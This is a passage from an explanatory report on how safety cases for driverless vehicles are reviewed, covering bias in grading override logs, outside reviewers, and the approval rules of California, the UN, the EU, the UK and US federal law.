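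Override records are particularly vulnerable to this because so many of them are ambiguous. In the earlier example of 500,000 test miles, reviewers gave 50 doubtful takeovers a *pᵢ* of 0.10 each, and the vehicle alone was estimated to have one collision in about 32,000 miles. If reviewers who hope to see the vehicle released choose 0.02, the lowest defensible value, the estimate improves by about a third, to one in about 44,000 miles, without anyone hiding or inventing data.

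Leveson's objection also applies to other methods, since someone filling in a checklist or calculating a crash rate can be just as biased. But a safety case starts from the conclusion its author wants, so it needs stronger protection against bias than most methods.

### Defeaters, separate authors and outside reviewers

One safeguard is to require staff to search for contrary evidence. *Reducing Risk in Safety Critical Systems through Early Safety Case Development* recommends building counterarguments into the case to expose weak assumptions and missing evidence. *CoDefeater* (2024) proposes using language models to find defeaters, which are reasons an argument in the case might fail. This could reduce the influence of staff whose jobs depend on the launch, but those staff will usually still decide which suggestions deserve an answer. A long list of resolved defeaters is also weak evidence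 of a serious search. An approver would learn more from how many defeaters led the company to narrow a claim, change the design or postpone a release.

At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are separate from those who develop and run the evaluation methods. The method owners check that the safety case describes their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This should help reduce errors that come from familiarity with a method. It does less to counter pressures that affect the whole company, since everyone involved works for Waymo.

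Several developers pay for outside reviews. Torc, which develops driverless trucks, will not release them until a third party has endorsed the safety case, so the reviewer can stop a launch, at least in principle. FreightWaves' *Third-party validation* reports that Gatik, another truck developer, hired the certification organisation TÜV SÜD and the safety company Edge Case to review more than 700 safety elements.

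Other reviews have a narrower scope. TÜV SÜD used policy documents and staff interviews to audit how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case, according to CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings Not* (2025). Edge Case reviewed Aurora's safety case in 2026 and, according to Aurora, found it "well-structured, substantively aligned with leading industry best practices, and actively maintained". All of this could be true of a safety case even if its top-level claim were false.

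Outside reviewers can also fail. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave criticised it for endorsing BAE's work without checking it properly. Reviewers may also be under pressure not to hold up a project. *Guidance on Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case*, from the IET, an engineering institution, cites a requirement that the assessor's plan minimise "disruption or delay to the target project". This is reasonable while the work is going well, but sometimes the assessor ought to recommend a delay.

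### Whether safety cases improve decisions

No controlled experiment seems to have compared release decisions made with and without a safety case. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence calls the safety case best practice, partly because almost all highly complex industries use one and because courts give written evidence more weight than verbal testimony. Neither reason shows that people who use safety cases make better decisions.

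Loba and colleagues designed a release process for four research vehicles, with five stages that ran from manual driving at about 5 km/h to a public demonstration on a test track in May 2023. Developers had to approve their own components, safety engineers checked the documents, and a certification agency recommended for or against release before a committee decided. Loba and colleagues observed that people on the project communicated better about risk because information no longer stayed with a few specialists. This is encouraging, but they were judging their own process and had no comparison group.

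Researchers could test whether safety cases help reviewers find flaws. They could plant a serious flaw in the override evidence of a real release dossier, then give half of the reviewers a safety case and the other half the same evidence as ordinary reports. If 40% of reviewers found the flaw with ordinary reports and 60% found it with a safety case, the study would need about 95 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding 190 qualified people would be expensive, which may be why nobody appears to have run this experiment.

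### Grading an override log

Until such evidence exists, reviewers can at least judge each part of a safety case more systematically. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that Goal Structuring Notation shows how an argument fits together but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Two papers presented at an SAE conference in April 2026 address this gap.

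*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) grades each claim for procedural support, meaning that a written process exists, and for implementation support, meaning that people applied it. It grades the status of the evidence separately. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) first compares the argument with safety cases that experts have already reviewed, then evaluates the quality of the evidence. Wagner has applied this method to cases from several developers.

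Suppose the shuttle's developer submits its trial log to support sub-claim 1, that the shuttle avoids collisions without human help. The log contains 120 overrides, and none of the replays ended in contact. The findings and the three-point scale (weak, partial, strong) are invented.

| Question | Finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural support: do written rules cover the work? | The rules define an override and say when to take over, but set no minimum length for replays | Partial |
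| Implementation support: did staff follow them? | Video from randomly chosen shifts shows 10 overrides, of which the log contains 8 | Weak |
| Evidence status: is the log current and approved? | A manager has approved it, but 70 of the 120 overrides involved older software | Partial |

Following Wagner, the reviewer would also look at how similar safety cases argue the point. A well-reviewed case might include a claim that the log is complete, which would make the lack of such a claim here an obvious gap. This comparison cannot reveal anything that the earlier cases also missed.

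The missing overrides are the most serious problem. If the log contains 80% of all overrides, about 30 are missing. With a sample of 10, the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and the number missing anywhere from 3 to 150. Nobody has replayed any of the missing overrides. The average of the three grades would hide this, and a clearer replay procedure would not make up for it. The reviewer should ask the developer to search the rest of the video, replay any overrides it finds, and rerun all the replays with the current software.

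The same log would get different grades if the claim were that the trial was safe to run. The instructions on when to take over are directly relevant to that claim, while the length of the replays hardly matters. The log's approval and date would be the same under either claim, which is a practical reason to grade the status of the evidence separately.

A high grade would mean that the evidence is trustworthy, not that it is favourable. If the developer found every missing override and one of the new replays showed the shuttle hitting a child, the log would deserve a better grade, but the replay would be strong evidence against sub-claim 1.

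## What regulators accept

Whether a company needs official approval to release a driverless vehicle depends on where the vehicle will drive. California requires a permit for each stage of testing and another for commercial service. The European Union requires type approval, in which a national authority certifies a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. US federal law has no approval step for automated driving. In 2026 California and the United Nations made the safety case central to approval but left manufacturers and assessors to work out how much evidence is enough.

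### California's three stages

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy commercially. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The law firm Covington notes that 200,000 of the million test miles required for heavy vehicles must be in California.

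The manufacturer also submits a description of its safety case and operating data from its tests. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must give public notice and be satisfied that the vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The rules do not define that phrase. Robotaxi companies must also meet the CPUC's separate requirements.

Approval covers a specific operation. Seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation, require a permit modification, which adds further mileage and safety case requirements. This rule fits the principle that a safety case holds only for a stated use and environment, but it may delay improvements as well as risky expansions.

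### What the test miles can show

Twenty cars averaging 20 mph for ten hours a day would complete 50,000 miles in under two weeks. By the 3 / *r* rule, 50,000 miles without a given kind of crash excludes only rates above 60 per million miles. The human benchmark for airbag-level crashes in the Phoenix area was 1.32 per million miles. Cars with ten times that rate would still have about a 52% chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without such a crash. For deaths, the required distance is 275 million miles, or 5,500 times the 50,000-mile minimum.

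Another problem with the first stage is that the safety driver prevents most of the collisions the car would otherwise have. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 5,000 miles and its drivers catch 99% of them. In 50,000 miles it will make about ten such errors and have a 90% chance of no collision. The DMV would need to know about those ten takeovers before the car operates without a driver, but the reports that replaced disengagement reports may omit them if nothing malfunctioned. The DMV would then have to find them in the safety case or ask for them.

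The miles are much more useful for measuring frequent events. If a driverless car gets stuck once every 5,000 miles, it will get stuck about ten times during the second stage. Ten events would put the true rate between one per 2,700 and one per 10,400 miles with 95% confidence, which is precise enough to plan a recovery service. The stage also gives remote staff and field crews practice before the public depends on them. The minimum is therefore a reasonable condition for applying, but weak evidence that a vehicle avoids serious crashes.

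### A description in place of all the evidence

The manufacturer's description must explain how the evidence supports the safety case. It need not include all the evidence, which the California DMV said could be "highly technical and voluminous". Covington counts 14 safety areas that the case must address. Some companies objected that this went beyond the usual definition of a safety case, such as the one in UL 4600, but the DMV disagreed.

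The DMV requires manufacturers to say which standards, methods and best practices they used, but does not prescribe a standard. It also removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, because a manufacturer has to keep revising the case throughout the system's life.

A description is easier to review, but it can omit what an assessor needs to know about interventions. The shuttle's developer could truthfully write that none of the logged overrides ended in contact when replayed, without mentioning that some overrides were missing from the log.

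The DMV could check a company's descriptions of takeovers by choosing 30 takeovers at random from the vehicles' raw data and asking for the video, sensor logs and replay of each. If the company had misclassified 10% of its takeovers, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling from the company's own list would not work as well, because the list might be incomplete.

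After approval, the DMV receives reports of mileage and of events such as collisions and immobilisations. Since July 2026, police can also issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. If safety requires it, the DMV can now limit a fleet's size, where and how fast it drives, and in what weather. It can therefore respond to worrying but inconclusive evidence with restrictions instead of suspending the whole service, as it did with Cruise in 2023.

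The rules may not last in their present form. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, has threatened legal action, and that some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

### Two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two instruments covering automated driving systems from SAE level 3 upwards. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The two have the same technical basis, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ in law.

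UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It is not yet in force, but it will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. Members that object, or give notice that they will not apply it from that date, will be exempt.

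Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It does not directly bind manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US federal road safety regulator NHTSA, says members are expected to start that process, but a member that concludes it cannot adopt the text can give written notice of the reason.

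### The audit, the safety case and the tests

Both instruments require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, which covers matters such as safety policy, responsibilities and training. Auditors of this system check the company's processes, so their findings are process evidence in Aurora's sense.

The official guidance, which is still a draft, will partly determine how much an audit reveals. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the UN working papers, describes a July 2026 proposal to delete an expectation that companies actively develop staff competence through structured training. Auditors would instead check that companies have and maintain training plans. A similar proposal drops the word "effective" from a passage about communication channels. This kind of audit would show that a process exists on paper but not whether anyone follows it. Uber's rules against phone use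 might have passed such an audit before the Tempe crash.

The manufacturer then presents a safety case to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the proposed guidance is that manufacturers should explain how they apply that standard, with no single approach presumed better. The authority that grants type approval reviews the case under Regulation 185, while the reviewer under the GTR depends on the country.

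The evidence comes from three kinds of testing:

- Virtual tests can cover thousands of variations of a situation, but the manufacturer has to show that the simulator is credible.
- Track tests use a real vehicle in situations too dangerous to stage on a street, such as a dummy stepping out from behind a van.
- Real-world tests expose the vehicle to events that nobody planned.

The assessor also runs confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal from spring 2026 would let the assessor base these tests on the safety case's claims and run them inside, at the edge of, or outside the operational design domain. For the shuttle, the assessor could start a trip in light rain and increase the rain until the vehicle should stop.

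Another proposal would require the manufacturer to analyse the root cause of collisions during road tests and, if the system contributed, to show before approval how it had fixed the problem. A takeover that prevented a collision would not trigger this requirement. Waymo's replays of takeovers predicted more contacts than its cars had, so an assessor should ask for the same analysis of takeovers that ended in contact when replayed.

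The root cause may be hard to find if one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. In October 2026, Japan asked the working group to consider specific requirements for such systems, because their decisions are hard to explain or reproduce.

### When the user has to take over

The UN rules distinguish between systems that rely on a fallback user, who must take over when asked, and systems that do not. For systems with a fallback user, the manufacturer needs evidence that people can take over safely, as well as evidence about the system's own driving.

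The draft text treats a user's gaze towards "the driving task relevant area" as one sign of suitable engagement. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the user must also be in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. The track experiments described earlier support this change, because some drivers crashed while looking at the object they hit. Its value depends largely on what counts as an appropriate response, since pressing a button on request would not show that a driver had understood the danger.

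The same group said that the text does not clearly define when a handover initiated by the system begins, which affects the evidence as well as the design. If a car tells the user to get ready and starts the handover five seconds later, a user who takes the wheel six seconds after the first message has a takeover time of either six seconds or one, depending on when the clock starts. The group proposed not counting an advance message as the start, so a dossier that follows this definition should also report when the message came.

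If the user does not respond in time, the group wants the car to abandon the handover and bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for broadly the same thing as a minimal risk condition. It also wants the system to reduce its control gradually during a handover, and to increase it again if the vehicle responds unsafely. These are proposals for the next phase of work, which runs until January 2029.

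The number of people in a handover test also matters. An earlier draft of the guidance discussed user numbers and statistical methods when explaining how much testing of the fallback response is sufficient, but an April 2026 revision removed that discussion. Another passage still encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants and says that participants should not all be engineers. The revision should have kept the discussion of statistical methods, because even if 30 people each take over successfully once, the 95% upper limit on the share who would fail is about 10%.

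### Remote intervention

The UN text mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Remote termination disables the automated driving feature until someone reverses the decision. Draft guidance lets a manufacturer use "remote intervention" to follow instructions from police and other road safety agents, although the term has no settled meaning.

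In October 2026, the UK proposed four categories: remote termination, fleet management, remote assistance and remote driving. It also suggested possible new requirements for how a system should behave when expected remote support does not arrive. These would cover delays like those during the San Francisco power cut.

Until the categories are settled, a manufacturer can avoid much of the confusion by stating in its safety case what remote staff may do and how long a vehicle may wait for them. An approver would then know which records to request.

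### Reports from vehicles in service

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events. The guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. It also covers failures to reach a safe state, but in July 2026 the drafting group removed some provisions about where a vehicle stops. The group postponed deciding what to do when the chosen stopping place contributes to a collision. A car that stops successfully in a dangerous place could therefore be hard to classify under the first version of the guidance.

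The European Commission has studied whether measures such as the distance to the vehicle ahead could give earlier warning, using data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. This distance separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash scored as riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time.

This is a good result for research, but crashes are so rare that the measure would produce many false alarms. A threshold that caught 80% of crashes might also flag about 20% of normal driving. At a rate of one crash per 100,000 driving segments, that would mean about 25,000 false alarms for each crash caught. The measure could still reveal a change across a whole fleet after a software update, where individual alarms matter less.

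### The EU and the UK

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Its current consolidated version dates from March 2026. The original version covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas or on predefined routes, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer documents the system and its safety management, a national authority assesses the documents and tests the vehicle, and the manufacturer reports on its safety in service.

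The regulation is clearer about remote staff than the UN text is. For instance, a remote intervention operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes, but may not drive the vehicle. The regulation also gives an indicative limit for the top claim of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At 30 mph this is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the US rate. By the 3 / *r* rule, confirming this rate would take 900 million miles without a death, so even a manufacturer with a numerical target has to rely mostly on argument.

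The EU is expected to add Regulation 185 to its type-approval system. Inside Global Tech says manufacturers will then need approval under the regulation to sell vehicles with level 3 automation or above there.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for vehicles to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. The government authorises vehicles, and a company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. Services with no user in charge also need a licensed operator. The Act makes it an offence to withhold relevant safety information or give false information, which could matter greatly for incident reports like Cruise's. It also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents.

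For vehicles with a user in charge, the Act protects that person from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while the system is in control. The protection ends if the person does not take over within the time allowed after a request. The manufacturer has to show that the request is clear and the time long enough, because both affect safety and criminal liability.

The Act leaves most of the detail on evidence to later regulations. In June 2025, the government brought the start of pilot passenger services forward to spring 2026 and planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. Permission for a pilot service is therefore different from authorisation under the full system.

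### US federal rules

The federal government mainly regulates vehicles, while states regulate licensing and road use. Federal safety standards apply to automated vehicles, but manufacturers certify their own compliance. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specific to automated driving systems was in force. Companies can publish voluntary safety self-assessments, which NHTSA neither approves nor comments on. Covington says these have tended to be high-level descriptions.

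NHTSA's Standing General Order, now in its third version, requires companies to report specified crashes if automated driving was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company must therefore report such a crash even if its safety driver took over just before it. However, the federal data omit crashes that a takeover prevented, which is the main weakness of any count of real collisions. The data also don't include the number of miles driven.

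The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a proposal in the House of Representatives, would make safety cases a federal requirement. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it asked for comments, open until July 2027, on possible chapters about safety cases, remote assistance and driverless deployment. The new guidance could improve the quality of safety cases, but it would not by itself give NHTSA the power to reject one.

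### Flexible cases or fixed pass marks

A representative of Japan told the World Forum in March 2026 that the UN drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*). The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. A single test course could hardly suit both a town shuttle and a motorway truck, and a manufacturer could tune its software to pass a published test.

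Flexibility also makes it harder for regulators to treat manufacturers equally. Suppose the average driver has four injury crashes per million miles, and drivers who are sober, rested and attentive have two. One manufacturer could use the average as its benchmark for a competent and careful driver, and another the stricter figure. Both could present a well-structured case, but the first manufacturer's vehicles could have twice as many injury crashes per mile as the second's and still meet their target.

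Mutual recognition makes this more important, because a manufacturer could apply in the country with the most lenient interpretation. Regulators could reduce the problem by setting the maximum injury rate and the benchmark while letting manufacturers choose how to show that they meet the limit. Regulators could update the limit as evidence from driverless fleets accumulates.

China's representative said that its national rules would build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China published the mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

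### Who gets to see the case

Manufacturers worry that outside reviewers will leak their secrets. The DMV, which can use such reviewers, says contracts will protect confidential information. Such contracts address the manufacturers' concern but do not help the public judge whether the DMV made a good decision.

Companies can reasonably keep source code and security weaknesses secret, because publishing them could help competitors or attackers. It is much harder for them to justify hiding how many takeovers ended in contact when replayed in simulation, since Waymo published this number for its Phoenix fleet in 2020. Regulators could require companies to publish the main claims, the definition of an intervention, the predicted crash rates and the later results, while letting them keep the technical evidence confidential.

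Information can also get lost between companies. In an October 2026 paper, the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency examined whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. Separate approval would avoid repeated assessments when several manufacturers use the same system, but the paper warned that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear. Aurora's disagreement with PACCAR over truck parts shows how a doubt can remain unresolved between a software developer and a vehicle maker.

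### Whether regulators can judge it

A full review takes a lot of skilled work. Aurora's safety case had nearly 10,000 requirements. At 15 minutes each, checking them once would take about 2,500 hours, or well over a year for one person, not counting any tests or questions. A regulator with several applicants and frequent changes would have to sample the evidence or hire help. Outside reviewers can supply expertise, but given the Nimrod case, the regulator still needs staff who can tell whether they have done their job.

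Authorities applying Regulation 185 will also have to interpret a new text. In September 2026, the UK found that some requirements had no specific provisions for assessing them and that some assessment provisions had no matching requirement. The official guidance should help, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as its possible adoption date. That is about two months after the regulation is due to take effect, so the first applicants may have to rely on a draft.

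A UN workshop met for the first time on 15 October 2026 so that authorities could compare how they apply the rules. It would help if they all reviewed the same invented safety case and override log, then compared their decisions. If some approved the vehicle and others refused, the guidance would need more work before authorities could trust mutual recognition.

The table compares the regimes as they stand in late 2026.

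| Regime | What the manufacturer submits | Evidence about interventions | Who checks | Reports from service | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Description of the safety case, test data and mileage | Takeovers after system failures; immobilisations in driverless tests; more on request | DMV, with outside help if needed | Events such as collisions and immobilisations, plus mileage | Adopted April 2026, with some duties phased in |
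| UN Regulation 185 | Safety management system, safety case and three kinds of test results | Tests of user handovers; remote functions mostly undefined | Type-approval authority | Significant safety events | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| UN GTR 26 | Broadly the same | Broadly the same | Depends on the country | Broadly the same | Needs national legislation or rules |
| EU 2022/1426 | System documents, safety management and test results | Evidence on remote operators where the design relies on them | National type-approval authority | Safety occurrences | In force for fully automated vehicles |
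| UK Act | Evidence that the vehicle meets the authorisation requirements | Handover requests for users in charge; details left to regulations | Government | Safety information and incidents | Full system planned for late 2027 |
| US federal | No safety case for approval; self-assessment is voluntary | Takeovers appear only if a reportable crash follows | NHTSA can investigate and seek recalls | Specified crashes | Crash reporting compulsory; safety case bill proposed |
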